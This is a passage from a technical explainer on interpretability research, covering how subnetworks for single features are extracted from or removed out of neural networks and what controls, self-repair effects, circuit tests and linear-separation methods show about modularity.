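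In the table, removing the dog subnetwork impairs dog detection but not cat detection. This shows that the full network depends on those weights to detect dogs, but not that the weights are specific to dogs. Dogs might be harder to detect, in which case any damage of that size would affect dog detection first. The removal in the last row rules this out because it impairs cat detection but not dog detection. Together, the two results are called a double dissociation.

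Features that share their early layers will fail this test. The dog subnetwork can't work without the network's edge detectors, but removing them would also make the network worse at recognising cats. An experimenter can instead remove only the weights that are in the dog mask and not in the cat mask, or leave the early layers intact. Lepori and colleagues masked only the later layers in many of their networks. A double dissociation then shows that the later layers separate the features, but not whether the earlier layers do.

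### Comparing with random masks and scrambled networks

The simplest control is a random mask of the same size. This control is easy to beat when testing whether a subnetwork works alone. Christopherson and colleagues' networks fell to 8.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, when random masks removed 90% of their weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) also found that randomly masked untrained networks stayed at chance. Beating a random mask shows only that the choice of weights matters. Random masks are more useful in removal tests, because losing any tenth of a network may do a lot of harm. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) compares removing a subnetwork that is critical for certain facts with removing an equally large random one. The random mask should also match the subnetwork's number of weights in each layer, since some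 layers are more fragile than others.

Running the whole search on an untrained network is a harder test to pass, because the search can exploit the random weights as fully as it exploits the trained ones. But untrained networks differ from trained ones in many ways, including the typical size of their activations. Conmy and colleagues therefore made a "reset network" by shuffling some of the trained weights and biases within each layer. This destroys the original behaviour but keeps the activations at a similar size. If a method still finds a circuit for the behaviour in the reset network, it probably also includes spurious parts in the circuits it finds in ordinary networks.

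Some searches rarely find features that a model hasn't learned. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in individual dimensions of language models' activations. The same search on random versions of three models found 0, 0 and 11 of 175 target features. A search that chooses a few dimensions has far fewer options than one that chooses among millions of weights, so it is less likely to succeed by accident.

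### Retraining what is left

After removing dog detection, an experimenter can briefly train the remaining network on dogs to see whether the ability returns. If it returns almost at once, much of the machinery was probably still there. For example, a little further training can restore hazardous knowledge that had apparently been removed from a language model. A dog subnetwork that is supposed to exclude cat detection can be tested the same way, by training it briefly on cats. When Michaud and colleagues retrained pruned networks on one task, they often partly restored the networks' ability to do another.

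But networks can also learn a feature quickly from scratch. Some of the sparse random networks in the clothing experiments started near chance and passed 83% after training on 5,000 pictures. So the experimenter needs a comparison, ideally a similar network trained on everything except dogs. If the damaged network learns to recognise dogs faster than the comparison network, it has kept something specific to dogs. If both learn equally fast, the experimenter can conclude little from the ability's return about what the removal left behind.

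Failure to relearn isn't conclusive either. More training, or different photographs, might still restore the ability.

### When another part takes over

A removal test can fail even when the experimenter has found the right part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that disabling one attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B caused another to increase its effect and make up for some of the loss. This happened even though Chinchilla was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause of such compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them.

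Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a part's direct contribution to a score with how much the score falls when they remove that part. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, so self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

The repair can be large. In the names task, a few attention heads in GPT-2 Small, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing them lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of a group of backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who looked only at the final answer would conclude that the name movers barely matter. Preventing the backup heads from responding confirmed that the repair depended on them.

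Removing a head can lower performance less than expected even when there is no spare detector. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), part of the apparent repair comes from heads that already counteract the main ones in the intact model. Suppose the main head adds 3 to the right name's score and a second head subtracts a third of whatever the main head adds, for a total of 2. Removing the main head leaves the second with nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, even though no other head has taken over.

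One way to look for real backups is to remove the subnetwork and run the search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four language models after finding circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. The second search found almost nothing, so there was probably no compact backup that the same method could detect, but it could have missed a backup spread over many connections. The completeness term in DiscoGP instead includes spare copies in the mask from the start.

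### Six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three of these requirements into statistical tests:

- Preservation: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better on a random example. A circuit fails if the evidence shows that it wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
- Localisation: after the circuit's removal, the remaining model's scores on the examples should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
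- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from an irrelevant path. The experimenters create such paths by adding random ones to the circuit.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers built to run known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Researchers had found the other four by hand in trained models, two in GPT-2 Small and two in very small transformers.

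| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (built in) | pass | pass | pass |
| Counting the share of x's (built in) | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated phrase (very small transformer) | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in a Python docstring (very small transformer) | fail | fail | pass |
| Names task (GPT-2 Small) | fail | fail | fail |
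| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 Small) | fail | fail | fail |

These tests are demanding. For example, a circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails the preservation test, because the test counts how often each does better and ignores by how much. For the same reason, a circuit with large errors in both directions could pass. A pass means only that the test did not find enough evidence of failure, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the preservation and localisation tests miss a real failure.

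The four hand-found circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The two from GPT-2 Small reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Removing any of the four did more harm than removing a random set of connections of the same size from outside it. But the circuits contained a lot of unnecessary connections. Shi and colleagues could delete about half of those in the later-year circuit and about a fifth of those in the names circuit with little effect.

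They also found a problem with removal tests. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the circuit's values with those from a matched input did more damage than replacing every value in the model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. A large drop after removal can therefore be partly due to the replacement values.

### Many subnetworks for one behaviour

Many different subnetworks may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test every possible subnetwork, or circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activity. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per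 circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carried its intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing those neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found perfect matches for both, 159 in all, so this test could not show which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

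As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

Counting circuits somewhat overstates the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit makes another working circuit. In the AND/XOR network, 16 of the 128 masks leave a perfect AND output. All 16 keep the same three weights and differ only in which of the other four they keep, so there is really only one AND detector. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in their networks.

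Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate than networks trained on one, though the decline levelled off after four gates. A network that learns more tasks with the same number of neurons presumably has fewer spare ways to do each one. Large models learn a huge number of tasks, so there is some hope that they also have fewer explanations for each. But they have far more neurons too, and nobody can list all their circuits to check.

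How much the extracted subnetwork varies between training runs also depends on the feature. Lepori and colleagues trained three masks for each of two features in the same ResNet-50 and measured their overlap, the number of weights in all three masks as a share of those in at least one. For "one shape is inside the other", the overlap was between 96% and 99% in every layer. For a feature based on the number of shapes, it ranged from 13% to 52%. The overlap between the two features' subnetworks was lower still in every layer. In the study of knowledge-critical subnetworks in GPT-2 Small, masks trained with different random seeds overlapped most in the final attention layer, but only by about 10%.

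Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that several valid explanations may be acceptable if each serves its purpose. This is convincing when the purpose is a small working model. A hospital that wants a compact disease detector needs to know that it works on new patients and doesn't rely on chest drains. It has no reason to care whether 84 others would have done as well, or whether the mask created the detector. Subnetworks that give the same answers on every test image may still differ on unusual ones, so the choice among them should depend on how they perform on the hardest images available.

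The choice of which weights to train may be similarly flexible. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds that pretrained language models contain many sparse sets of weights suitable for further training by reinforcement learning, and that a large enough random set reliably works.

The reply is much weaker if the goal is to explain a network or remove an ability from it. Finding one of several dog detectors doesn't show how the network normally recognises dogs, and deleting that one may leave the others working.

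## What has been found when single features were cut out of ordinary networks?

Most neural networks are trained only to give the right answers, not to keep their features separate. When researchers have cut out a subnetwork for one feature from such a network, the subnetwork has usually kept that feature. They have succeeded much less consistently in excluding the other features from it, or in removing one feature from a network without harming the rest.

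### Addition and multiplication

In 2020, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two numbers between 0 and 99 and to output the last two digits of the result. For 47 and 85, the answers are 32 (from 132) and 95 (from 3,995). Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and two extra inputs told the network which one to perform. Once the network could do both almost perfectly, they froze its weights and trained one mask on addition problems and another on multiplication problems. They then tested each subnetwork alone, as well as what remained of the network without it. These are the results for a plain layered network, where guessing would be right 1% of the time:

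| Weights in use | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Addition subnetwork | 100% | 0% |
| Multiplication subnetwork | 1% | 100% |
| All except the addition subnetwork | 13% | 69% |
| All except the multiplication subnetwork | 20% | 17% |

Addition and multiplication each have a working subnetwork that can't do the other operation. Given numbers to multiply, the addition subnetwork usually added them. The multiplication subnetwork needed 3.8 times as many weights as the addition subnetwork.

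Removing the subnetworks separated the two abilities less cleanly. Without the addition weights, the network lost most of its ability to add and almost a third of its ability to multiply. Without the multiplication weights, it could do neither reliably. The AND/XOR network behaves similarly, because XOR uses the two weights that AND needs to receive its inputs.

Csordás and colleagues repeated the experiment with an LSTM, a network that processes its input in several steps and uses the same weights each time. Again, each subnetwork did its own operation perfectly and was right no more than 3% of the time on the other. But removing either subnetwork reduced accuracy on both operations to 6% or less. Testing the subnetworks only on their own would have made this network look just as modular as the first.

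The masks probably didn't create these abilities. Csordás and colleagues tested this by masking only the early layers or only the later layers of some of their networks. If masking had changed how a network works out its answers, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones, but in almost every case accuracy fell only slightly.

### Two copies of the same operation

In a second task, the networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output both a + b and c + d, again keeping only the last two digits. They learned two largely separate adders, whereas a programmer would write one piece of code for addition and use it twice.

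Removing the weights for the first sum left the layered network with 20% accuracy on that sum and 94% on the second. Removing the weights for the second sum left it with 92% on the first and 21% on the second. This is a double dissociation. The LSTM's was almost perfect, since removing the weights for either sum left it with 2% accuracy on that sum and at least 99% on the other.

Two copies of addition, each with its own inputs and outputs, were therefore easier to separate than addition and multiplication, which had to use the same ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on whether two functions have the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions are. If this holds more widely, dogs and cats should be hard to separate, since a network has to detect both from the same pixels.

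The double dissociation is also less impressive because the two sums have separate inputs. A mask that removes the connections from a and b disables the first sum, whatever the hidden layers do. Csordás and colleagues therefore removed only the first sum's weights in the hidden layers. In one version, they kept only the input and output connections that a mask trained on the full task had selected, and the layered network scored 7% on the first sum and 62% on the second. In the other, they kept every input and output connection, and accuracy was about 90% on both sums.

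The network therefore seems to have had spare adders for the first sum, which could work only when all the input and output connections were in place. Csordás and colleagues say the cause is still unclear. The extracted adder was real, but removing it from the hidden layers hardly affected the network's ability to add.

### A subnetwork narrower than the feature

An extracted subnetwork may also cover only part of the intended feature. Csordás and colleagues trained a separate transformer for each of five school mathematics tasks, such as sorting numbers or solving linear equations, using easy, medium and hard problems. They then trained masks on the easy problems alone. The resulting subnetworks did worse on hard problems than subnetworks from masks trained on all three levels, although the same rules apply at every level.

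So the network that sorted numbers didn't use a single sorting module for every list. Some of its weights mattered only for harder lists. Similarly, someone who extracts a dog detector using clear photographs of dogs in parks may discard the weights needed to recognise a dog half hidden behind a sofa.

### Two conditions learned together

In the arithmetic tasks, the training data specified which operation to perform. Lepori and colleagues studied networks trained only on rules that combined two features. The rules in their odd-one-out pictures drew on three features: whether one shape is inside another, whether the shapes touch, and how many shapes there are.

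They also made a version with sentences for BERT-Small. The two conditions were that the subject is singular and that the verb is singular. In one set, three of the sentences met both conditions, as in "the author in front of the ministers is short". The fourth had a singular subject but a plural verb, as in "the picture by the ministers interest people".

Lepori and colleagues found signs of separate modules in BERT-Small and in two kinds of image network, ResNet-50 and a wider version of it. The subnetwork for a condition did better on that condition than on the other, and the rest of the network did worse on it. This was much clearer for some features than for others. In ResNet-50 networks trained on touching and number, for example, the subnetwork for touching separated well, but the weights for number seemed to be spread more widely. A third kind of image network, the vision transformer,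 never learned the tasks well enough to be tested.

BERT-Small's subnetworks separated more reliably when it was pretrained on ordinary text than when it started from random weights. This comparison leaves out two of the 12 pretrained networks because they failed to learn the task. Pretraining gave the image networks no clear advantage.

These results are probably close to a best case, given how Lepori and colleagues chose their mask settings. They also trained without dropout, because dropout makes networks more robust to the removal of a subnetwork. The language results are the most convincing, since untrained copies of BERT-Small didn't show the same pattern. They suggest that a network can develop partly separate detectors for two features even if no training example labels either one by itself.

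### Filters in image networks

A feature can also be something a network detects on the way to its answer. Convolutional networks, a common type of image network, contain filters that each test every position in an image for the same pattern. Each filter is made up of small grids of weights called kernels, one for each filter in the previous layer. Hamblin and colleagues tried to reproduce a single filter's output with as few of the preceding kernels as possible.

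In AlexNet, an image network from 2012, 13 of the 12,864 kernels were enough to closely reproduce the output of one third-layer filter across 2,000 photographs. The 13 kernels appeared to respond mainly to a magenta dot to the right of centre. Other filters needed many more kernels, and their output changed quickly as kernels were removed.

Another AlexNet filter responded to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines, so it was in effect a merged "terrier or cylinder" detector. Hamblin and colleagues could partly separate this filter into its two features, whereas no mask could separate the merged "AND or XOR" network. They selected one set of kernels using the terrier images and another using the cylinder images. As they removed more kernels, each set preserved responses to its own images longer than responses to the other images. The two sets shared most of the first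 layer's kernels and diverged in later layers.

As a control, they mixed the terriers and cylinders, split the images randomly into two halves, and selected kernels for each half. The two sets of kernels were almost identical, so the earlier difference must have come from what the images showed. However, this AlexNet had been trained with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero, which may have made its features easier to separate than those of an ordinary network.

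A third filter responded to circles. Hamblin and colleagues found separate sets of kernels for arcs at different angles, with less than 10% overlap between sets. Each set detected its arc at many sizes. The filter also had kernels that lowered its output for right-angled corners. Without them, it might respond to squares too. A good circle detector may therefore need something like a corner detector, just as the XOR detector needs AND.

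### One category out of many

Most image classifiers have a separate output for each category, so their features are separated at the last layer. Csordás and colleagues tested how far back into the network this separation extends. They used CIFAR-10, whose ten categories include airplanes, birds, cats, dogs and ships. They trained one mask on all ten categories and ten more masks that each left out a different category. The last layer always kept the weights chosen for all ten, so any drop in performance had to come from earlier layers.

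When the weights for one category were removed from a small network, its accuracy on that category fell by 40 to 60%. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by almost 100%. Accuracy on the other categories barely changed. Without the weights for airplanes, the small network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Without the weights for cats, it got better at recognising dogs, and vice versa.

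This seems to be strong evidence that each category depends on some weights of its own, but the masks may have suppressed the missing category as well as discarding weights that only it needed. When a mask's training data contain no airplanes, "airplane" is never the right answer, so training also favors cutting weights that raise the airplane score.

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, studied how much of a network each category needs. They extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories in AlexNet. For each one, they:

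1. scored every weight by its estimated contribution to the category's output
2. removed the lowest-scoring weights first, stopping when accuracy fell below a threshold
3. adjusted one number, the bias of the output, to correct for any overall shift in its value
4. tested the circuit on new photographs.

In the test, the circuit's output replaced the original output for its category, while the other 999 outputs still came from the full network. Average accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network. The circuits contained about half of the network's weights on average, though this varied a lot between categories.

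This is a modest reduction for a circuit that drops 999 of 1,000 categories. A more thorough search might find smaller circuits, because Andrade and Konkle scored each weight once and didn't train masks. The test also shows only that the circuit's score is useful when compared with the scores for other categories, not that the circuit could detect a terrier on its own.

Some pairs of circuits were quite distinct, but most overlapped heavily. Circuits this large will overlap somewhat by chance. If two circuits each contain a random half of the network's weights, about a third of the weights that are in at least one circuit will be in both.

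The CIFAR-10 results are compatible with heavy overlap between the weights used to recognise different things. Suppose recognising an airplane takes 1,000 weights, of which 950 also help to recognise other things. Removing the other 50 may destroy airplane detection while leaving the network's other abilities intact. But a subnetwork that detects airplanes would still need all 1,000, including many that also detect parts of birds and ships.

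### A detector also has to recognise what to reject

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) wanted to make networks easier to reuse, as programmers reuse code. For example, if one classifier recognises the digits 0 to 9 and another the letters A to J, someone might want to combine the parts for 0 to 9, A and B without further training.

The experiments used 16 small classifiers for digits, letters, clothes and Japanese characters. Each had ten categories and between one and four hidden layers of 49 neurons. The part for the digit 0 was extracted by running images of 0 through the network and removing the connections that these images didn't use. The extracted part labelled every image as a 0. The selection hadn't favoured weights that respond to other digits, so the extracted part could not reject those digits.

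Pan and Rajan therefore also ran images of the other categories through the network and restored connections that these images used. They tried several rules for choosing which to restore. To test each rule, they ran all ten modules on each image and chose the category whose module had the highest confidence. With the rule that gave the least overlap between modules, average accuracy was only 22.9%. Restoring just the connections most strongly involved in recognising the other categories worked far better. With some further changes, the modules lost an average of only 0.01% in accuracy compared with the original classifiers.

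The successful modules overlapped substantially. The average similarity between modules ranged from 0.40 to 0.75, depending on the classifier, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. The modules also weren't strict subnetworks, because Pan and Rajan merged the outputs for the nine unwanted categories into one and averaged their weights.

Pairs of modules generally worked about as well as new networks trained to tell the same two categories apart. One exception was a pair of modules for shirts and T-shirts, which was right 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. A network trained on just those two categories was right 84.7% of the time.

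For features like these, a detector for A without B must still have some information about B. A dog detector that has to reject cats needs to respond to something that distinguishes the two. It doesn't need a cat output, but it probably needs some of the weights that the network uses to recognise cats.

### Removing a misleading cue

A hospital may want a classifier to detect collapsed lungs without relying on chest drains, but the classifier has only one output, and the presence of a drain influences it. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) looked for less biased subnetworks in classifiers that had learned to rely on features like this. Their method, BISE, removes whole neurons or filters and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

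BISE trains a mask to make the network give the right answers while making the cue hard to read from its last hidden layer. When scoring the answers, it gives extra weight to examples where the cue is misleading. If there are ten categories and the cue matches the right answer in 99% of the training images, each conflicting image counts 891 times as much as each matching one. To make the cue hard to read, BISE trains an additional classifier to detect it in the last hidden layer and penalises the mask when the classifier succeeds.

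The table shows accuracy on test data in which the cue is no longer useful. For toxic comments, it shows accuracy in the worst group. The last column gives the accuracy when the researchers used a separate set of unbiased examples to choose the best mask found during training.

| Task and misleading cue | Cue matches in training | Full network | Final mask | Best mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, background colour | 99% | 88.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
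| Digits, background colour | 99.7% | 66.1% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, type of image distortion | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10, type of image distortion | 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | – |
| Toxic comments, sensitive terms | – | 59.6% | 67.9% | 80.4% |

In another test, the network had to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, with the person's apparent gender as the misleading cue. BISE raised accuracy from 76.5% to about 90% while removing about two-thirds of the network. In the digit experiments, removing the filters with the smallest weights never improved on the full network, so it matters which neurons are removed.

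BISE normally needs labels for the cue, but De Moura Matos and colleagues also tried it without them. They trained a second network on the hair-colour task very briefly and used its answers in place of the missing labels. Networks tend to learn misleading cues first, so the second network's mistakes were likely to be on examples where the cue conflicted with the right answer. This version still reached 87.5%.

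In the digit experiments, BISE's subnetworks clearly relied less on background colour, but their accuracy gains don't show that they had stopped representing it. Accuracy was 91.9% with neither the extra weight on conflicting examples nor the penalty for representing the colour. The extra weight alone raised it to 96.0%, and adding the penalty raised it only to 96.1%.

BISE failed on CIFAR-10 when the cue matched in 99% or more of the training images. De Moura Matos and colleagues note that the method can succeed only if the network contains an unbiased subnetwork. These networks may not have contained one, or there may have been too few conflicting images to find it. BISE also made little progress on digits with two misleading background colours. When both colours conflicted with the digit, accuracy rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%.

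### When the unwanted task comes back

Removing most of a network's neurons doesn't necessarily remove its unwanted abilities. Michaud and colleagues tested this with a version of their parity task in which networks learned two families of tasks. Each family had three simple tasks, each with its own three bits, and a composite task that used all nine. The families had no bits in common, so there was no obvious need for them to share neurons.

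Some neurons nevertheless mattered to both families in network after network. Michaud and colleagues removed the neurons that mattered least to the first composite task, then trained the remaining network on that task for 1,000 steps, too few to learn it from scratch. They removed as many neurons as they could while still recovering 98% accuracy after this training.

At that point, a little training on the second composite task often partly restored it too. The results varied widely across 25 networks with five widths and five random seeds, even among networks of the same width. The random starting weights alone could therefore determine whether two unrelated features were separable.

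Michaud and colleagues mostly solved this problem by training the network for 10,000 more steps on the first composite task before pruning it. In this training they used the group lasso, the penalty that concentrates weights in fewer neurons. They could then remove many more neurons without losing the first task, and they couldn't recover the second at any level of pruning. This is a practical way to make a narrow network, but because of the extra training, it doesn't show that the two tasks were separate in the original network.

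In an experiment with handwritten digits, Michaud and colleagues cut a network of 2,400 hidden neurons down to fewer than 25 that could recognise even digits. Pruning to the final size at once and then repairing the damage usually worked best. The experiment has a similar limitation, because they didn't test whether the small networks could still recognise odd digits or quickly relearn them.

### Code and other text in language models

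In 2023, one researcher tried to remove the ability to write code from Meta's language models OPT and Galactica while preserving their other abilities, and also tried the reverse. To remove coding, the researcher measured how often each MLP neuron was active on code relative to general text, deleted the neurons with the highest ratios, and repeated this many times. The researcher used a similar procedure to select neurons in the attention heads.

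After each round, the researcher measured how well the model predicted the next word or symbol in both kinds of text. These measurements gave a separability score, where 0% means that both abilities declined together and 100% means that one disappeared completely before the other declined at all.

| Abilities to separate | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Code and general text | about 45–65% | up to about 65–75% |
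| Python and other code | about 0–20% | about 20–35% |

Coding was therefore partly separable from general text, but Python was hard to separate from other programming languages, as expected if they rely on mostly the same skills. The general text also contained some code, which probably lowered the first row's scores. MLP neurons were easier to separate than attention neurons, so the MLP blocks may be more specialised. The larger models did somewhat better in both comparisons, though the scores depend on the pruning method as well as the model. The researcher didn't retrain the pruned models to see whether the lost ability would return.

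Michaud and colleagues retrained their models when they tried to extract a network for Python from Llama-3.2-1B. In one comparison, they removed half of the model's MLP neurons and a fifth of the dimensions of its residual stream, the running total that every block reads from and adds to. Removing the parts that seemed to matter least to Python worked better at first than removing random ones, but the difference almost disappeared with further training. When the targeted version had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3, the random version's loss was 1.301.

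One explanation is that Llama has no separate group of Python neurons. If the relevant features are spread across almost all neurons, any half of the neurons will contain a similar share of them. The method for choosing parts may also have been poor. The estimated importance of MLP neurons matched their true importance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.80 on a logarithmic scale. For the dimensions of the residual stream, the correlation was only 0.05, so choosing them by estimated importance was hardly better than choosing at random.

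The targeted version's early lead suggests that some neurons mattered more to Python than others, and thousands of steps of further training may have hidden the difference.

Michaud and colleagues relate such experiments to the question of why language models are general. If a model is general because it has learned a huge number of specialised skills, it should be possible in principle to transfer the skills for one job into a much smaller model. But if its abilities come mostly from a single general method of reasoning, a model that is equally good at programming may need nearly all of that method, and leaving out Roman history and cooking would not make it much smaller.

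## Can features that share neurons still be separated?

Removing weights or neurons can separate two features only if each feature has some of its own. But two features can share every neuron in a layer and still be separate in another sense. Suppose a layer stores two features, A and B, in two neurons:

- n1 = A + B
- n2 = A − B

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both neurons respond to both features, so removing either neuron damages both detectors. Without n2, A alone looks the same as B alone, because n1 is 1 in both cases. Without n1, an input with both features looks the same as one with neither, because n2 is 0 in both cases.

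With both neurons in place, later layers can read A exactly as (n1 + n2)/2 and B exactly as (n1 − n2)/2. A pushes the activity in the direction (1, 1) and B pushes it in the direction (1, −1), which is at right angles to the first. An experimenter can therefore remove A without changing B's contribution by subtracting (n1 + n2)/2 from both neurons, or remove B by subtracting (n1 − n2)/2 from n1 and adding it to n2.

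| A | B | n1, n2 | Without A's direction | Without B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

This is a double dissociation, and no choice of neurons would produce one.

### Neurons, rotations and general linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separations like this in trained networks. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks: one for A, one for B and one for everything else. They test three levels of separation, which give Q more and more freedom:

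- Neurons: Q can only reorder the neurons, so every neuron belongs to a single block.
- Rotations: Q can turn the axes but has to preserve all lengths and angles. A turn of 45 degrees separates A and B in the example above.
- General linear maps: Q can also stretch and skew the activity, as long as the change is reversible.

The third level is needed if, for example, n1 = A + B and n2 = B. The directions are now (1, 0) for A and (1, 1) for B, which are 45 degrees apart. A rotation can't put them on separate axes, because it preserves the angle between them. A general linear map can do so by outputting n1 − n2 = A and n2 = B. If the two directions were almost parallel, the map would have to magnify tiny differences between the neurons, so Saha and colleagues limit how unevenly Q can stretch.

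To test a separation, they run the network, set one block to zero at every step, convert the result back into neuron activity and let the network continue. They summarise the outcome in a double-dissociation index:

index = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops)

For example, suppose removing A's block lowers accuracy on A by 60 percentage points and on B by 10, while removing B's block lowers accuracy on B by 50 points and on A by 5. The index is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If the difference is negative, it counts as 0.

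### Separate tasks in networks without specialised neurons

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. Each network had 256 neurons and reached more than 95% accuracy on every task. Two of the tasks, pointing in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, have no computation in common.

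Some networks used softplus neurons, a smooth version of ReLU neurons, and others used tanh neurons, whose activations range from −1 to 1. A neuron counted as specialised if the variance of its activity was more than three times as high in one task as in the other. By this measure, 74% of the neurons in the softplus network were specialised, but only 30% of those in the tanh network. Earlier researchers had concluded from such measurements that tanh networks lack modular structure.

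| Level of separation | Index, softplus network | Index, tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus network was already fairly modular at the level of neurons. In the tanh network, removing a task's most specialised neurons did as much damage to the other task, and a search for a better division of the neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Rotations and general linear maps revealed a clear separation. (A general linear map can do anything that a rotation can, so its slightly lower score in the softplus network must come from an imperfect search.)

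In a second experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy signals for motion and colour, along with a cue for which one to report. Here even rotations failed, with an index near zero, but general linear maps worked. These are the average accuracies, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
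| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

The index for this table is about 0.28. The last row shows that the rest of the activity also matters, about equally for both tasks. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion signal and the one that best predicted the colour signal. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network hardly depended on them, although both signals were easy to read from them.

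A flexible linear map might itself create a separation, just as a mask can create a detector. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion and colour networks. The maps they had trained gave an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps that stretched the activity just as unevenly and 0.01 for maps trained with shuffled answers. The separation was therefore probably already present in the networks.

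The maps also couldn't separate every pair of tasks. Saha and colleagues tried to separate comparing two stimuli from comparing them after a delay between the two, which also requires memory. The index never rose above about 0.05 with any settings they used, for either softplus or tanh neurons. They got the same result for another pair of tasks that share a core computation. So changing the axes can help when two features share neurons, but it apparently can't help much when one feature's computation is part of the other's, as with AND and XOR.

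### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to image models, to separate the content of a picture from its style. They combined 100 photographs with 100 painting styles, so each of the 10,000 test images shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For each image, they found the 99 most similar images according to the style block and the 99 most similar according to the content block.

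With a general linear map, an image's neighbours in the style block of the image model Swin-Base shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content block did. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 with a division of the neurons, which is almost no separation. The pattern was weaker for content, with ratios of 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. ResNets were the main exception, with ratios below 1.3 even for general linear maps. Saha and colleagues found a similar separation between grammar and meaning in three language models.

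These results are weaker evidence than those from the recurrent networks. All the tests on vision and language models, including those in the appendix, measured which images or sentences were similar, although the abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation. The tests show that the models represent content and style in different directions, but not that removing the content directions would stop a model from recognising objects while leaving its judgement of textures intact. Saha and colleagues name testing this as a natural next step.

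### Steering one concept often changes others

Intervening on language models has given less encouraging results. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar that let them control four concepts: tense, active or passive voice, sentiment, and subject area. They ran the sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained sparse autoencoders on the activity in one layer. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a long list of directions and describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few of them.

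The directions looked well separated at first. Most carried information about only one concept, though fully capturing a concept usually took about ten directions. The researchers then steered the models by finding the direction that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "past tense" or "positive sentiment", and setting that direction to five times its highest normal value. Probes on the models' final layers measured how much this changed each concept.

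Steering usually had the intended effect, but it often changed other concepts too. The selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were correlated in training. So the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect, although each sum includes seven to nine of them. A few directions scored much higher than average, up to 1.29.

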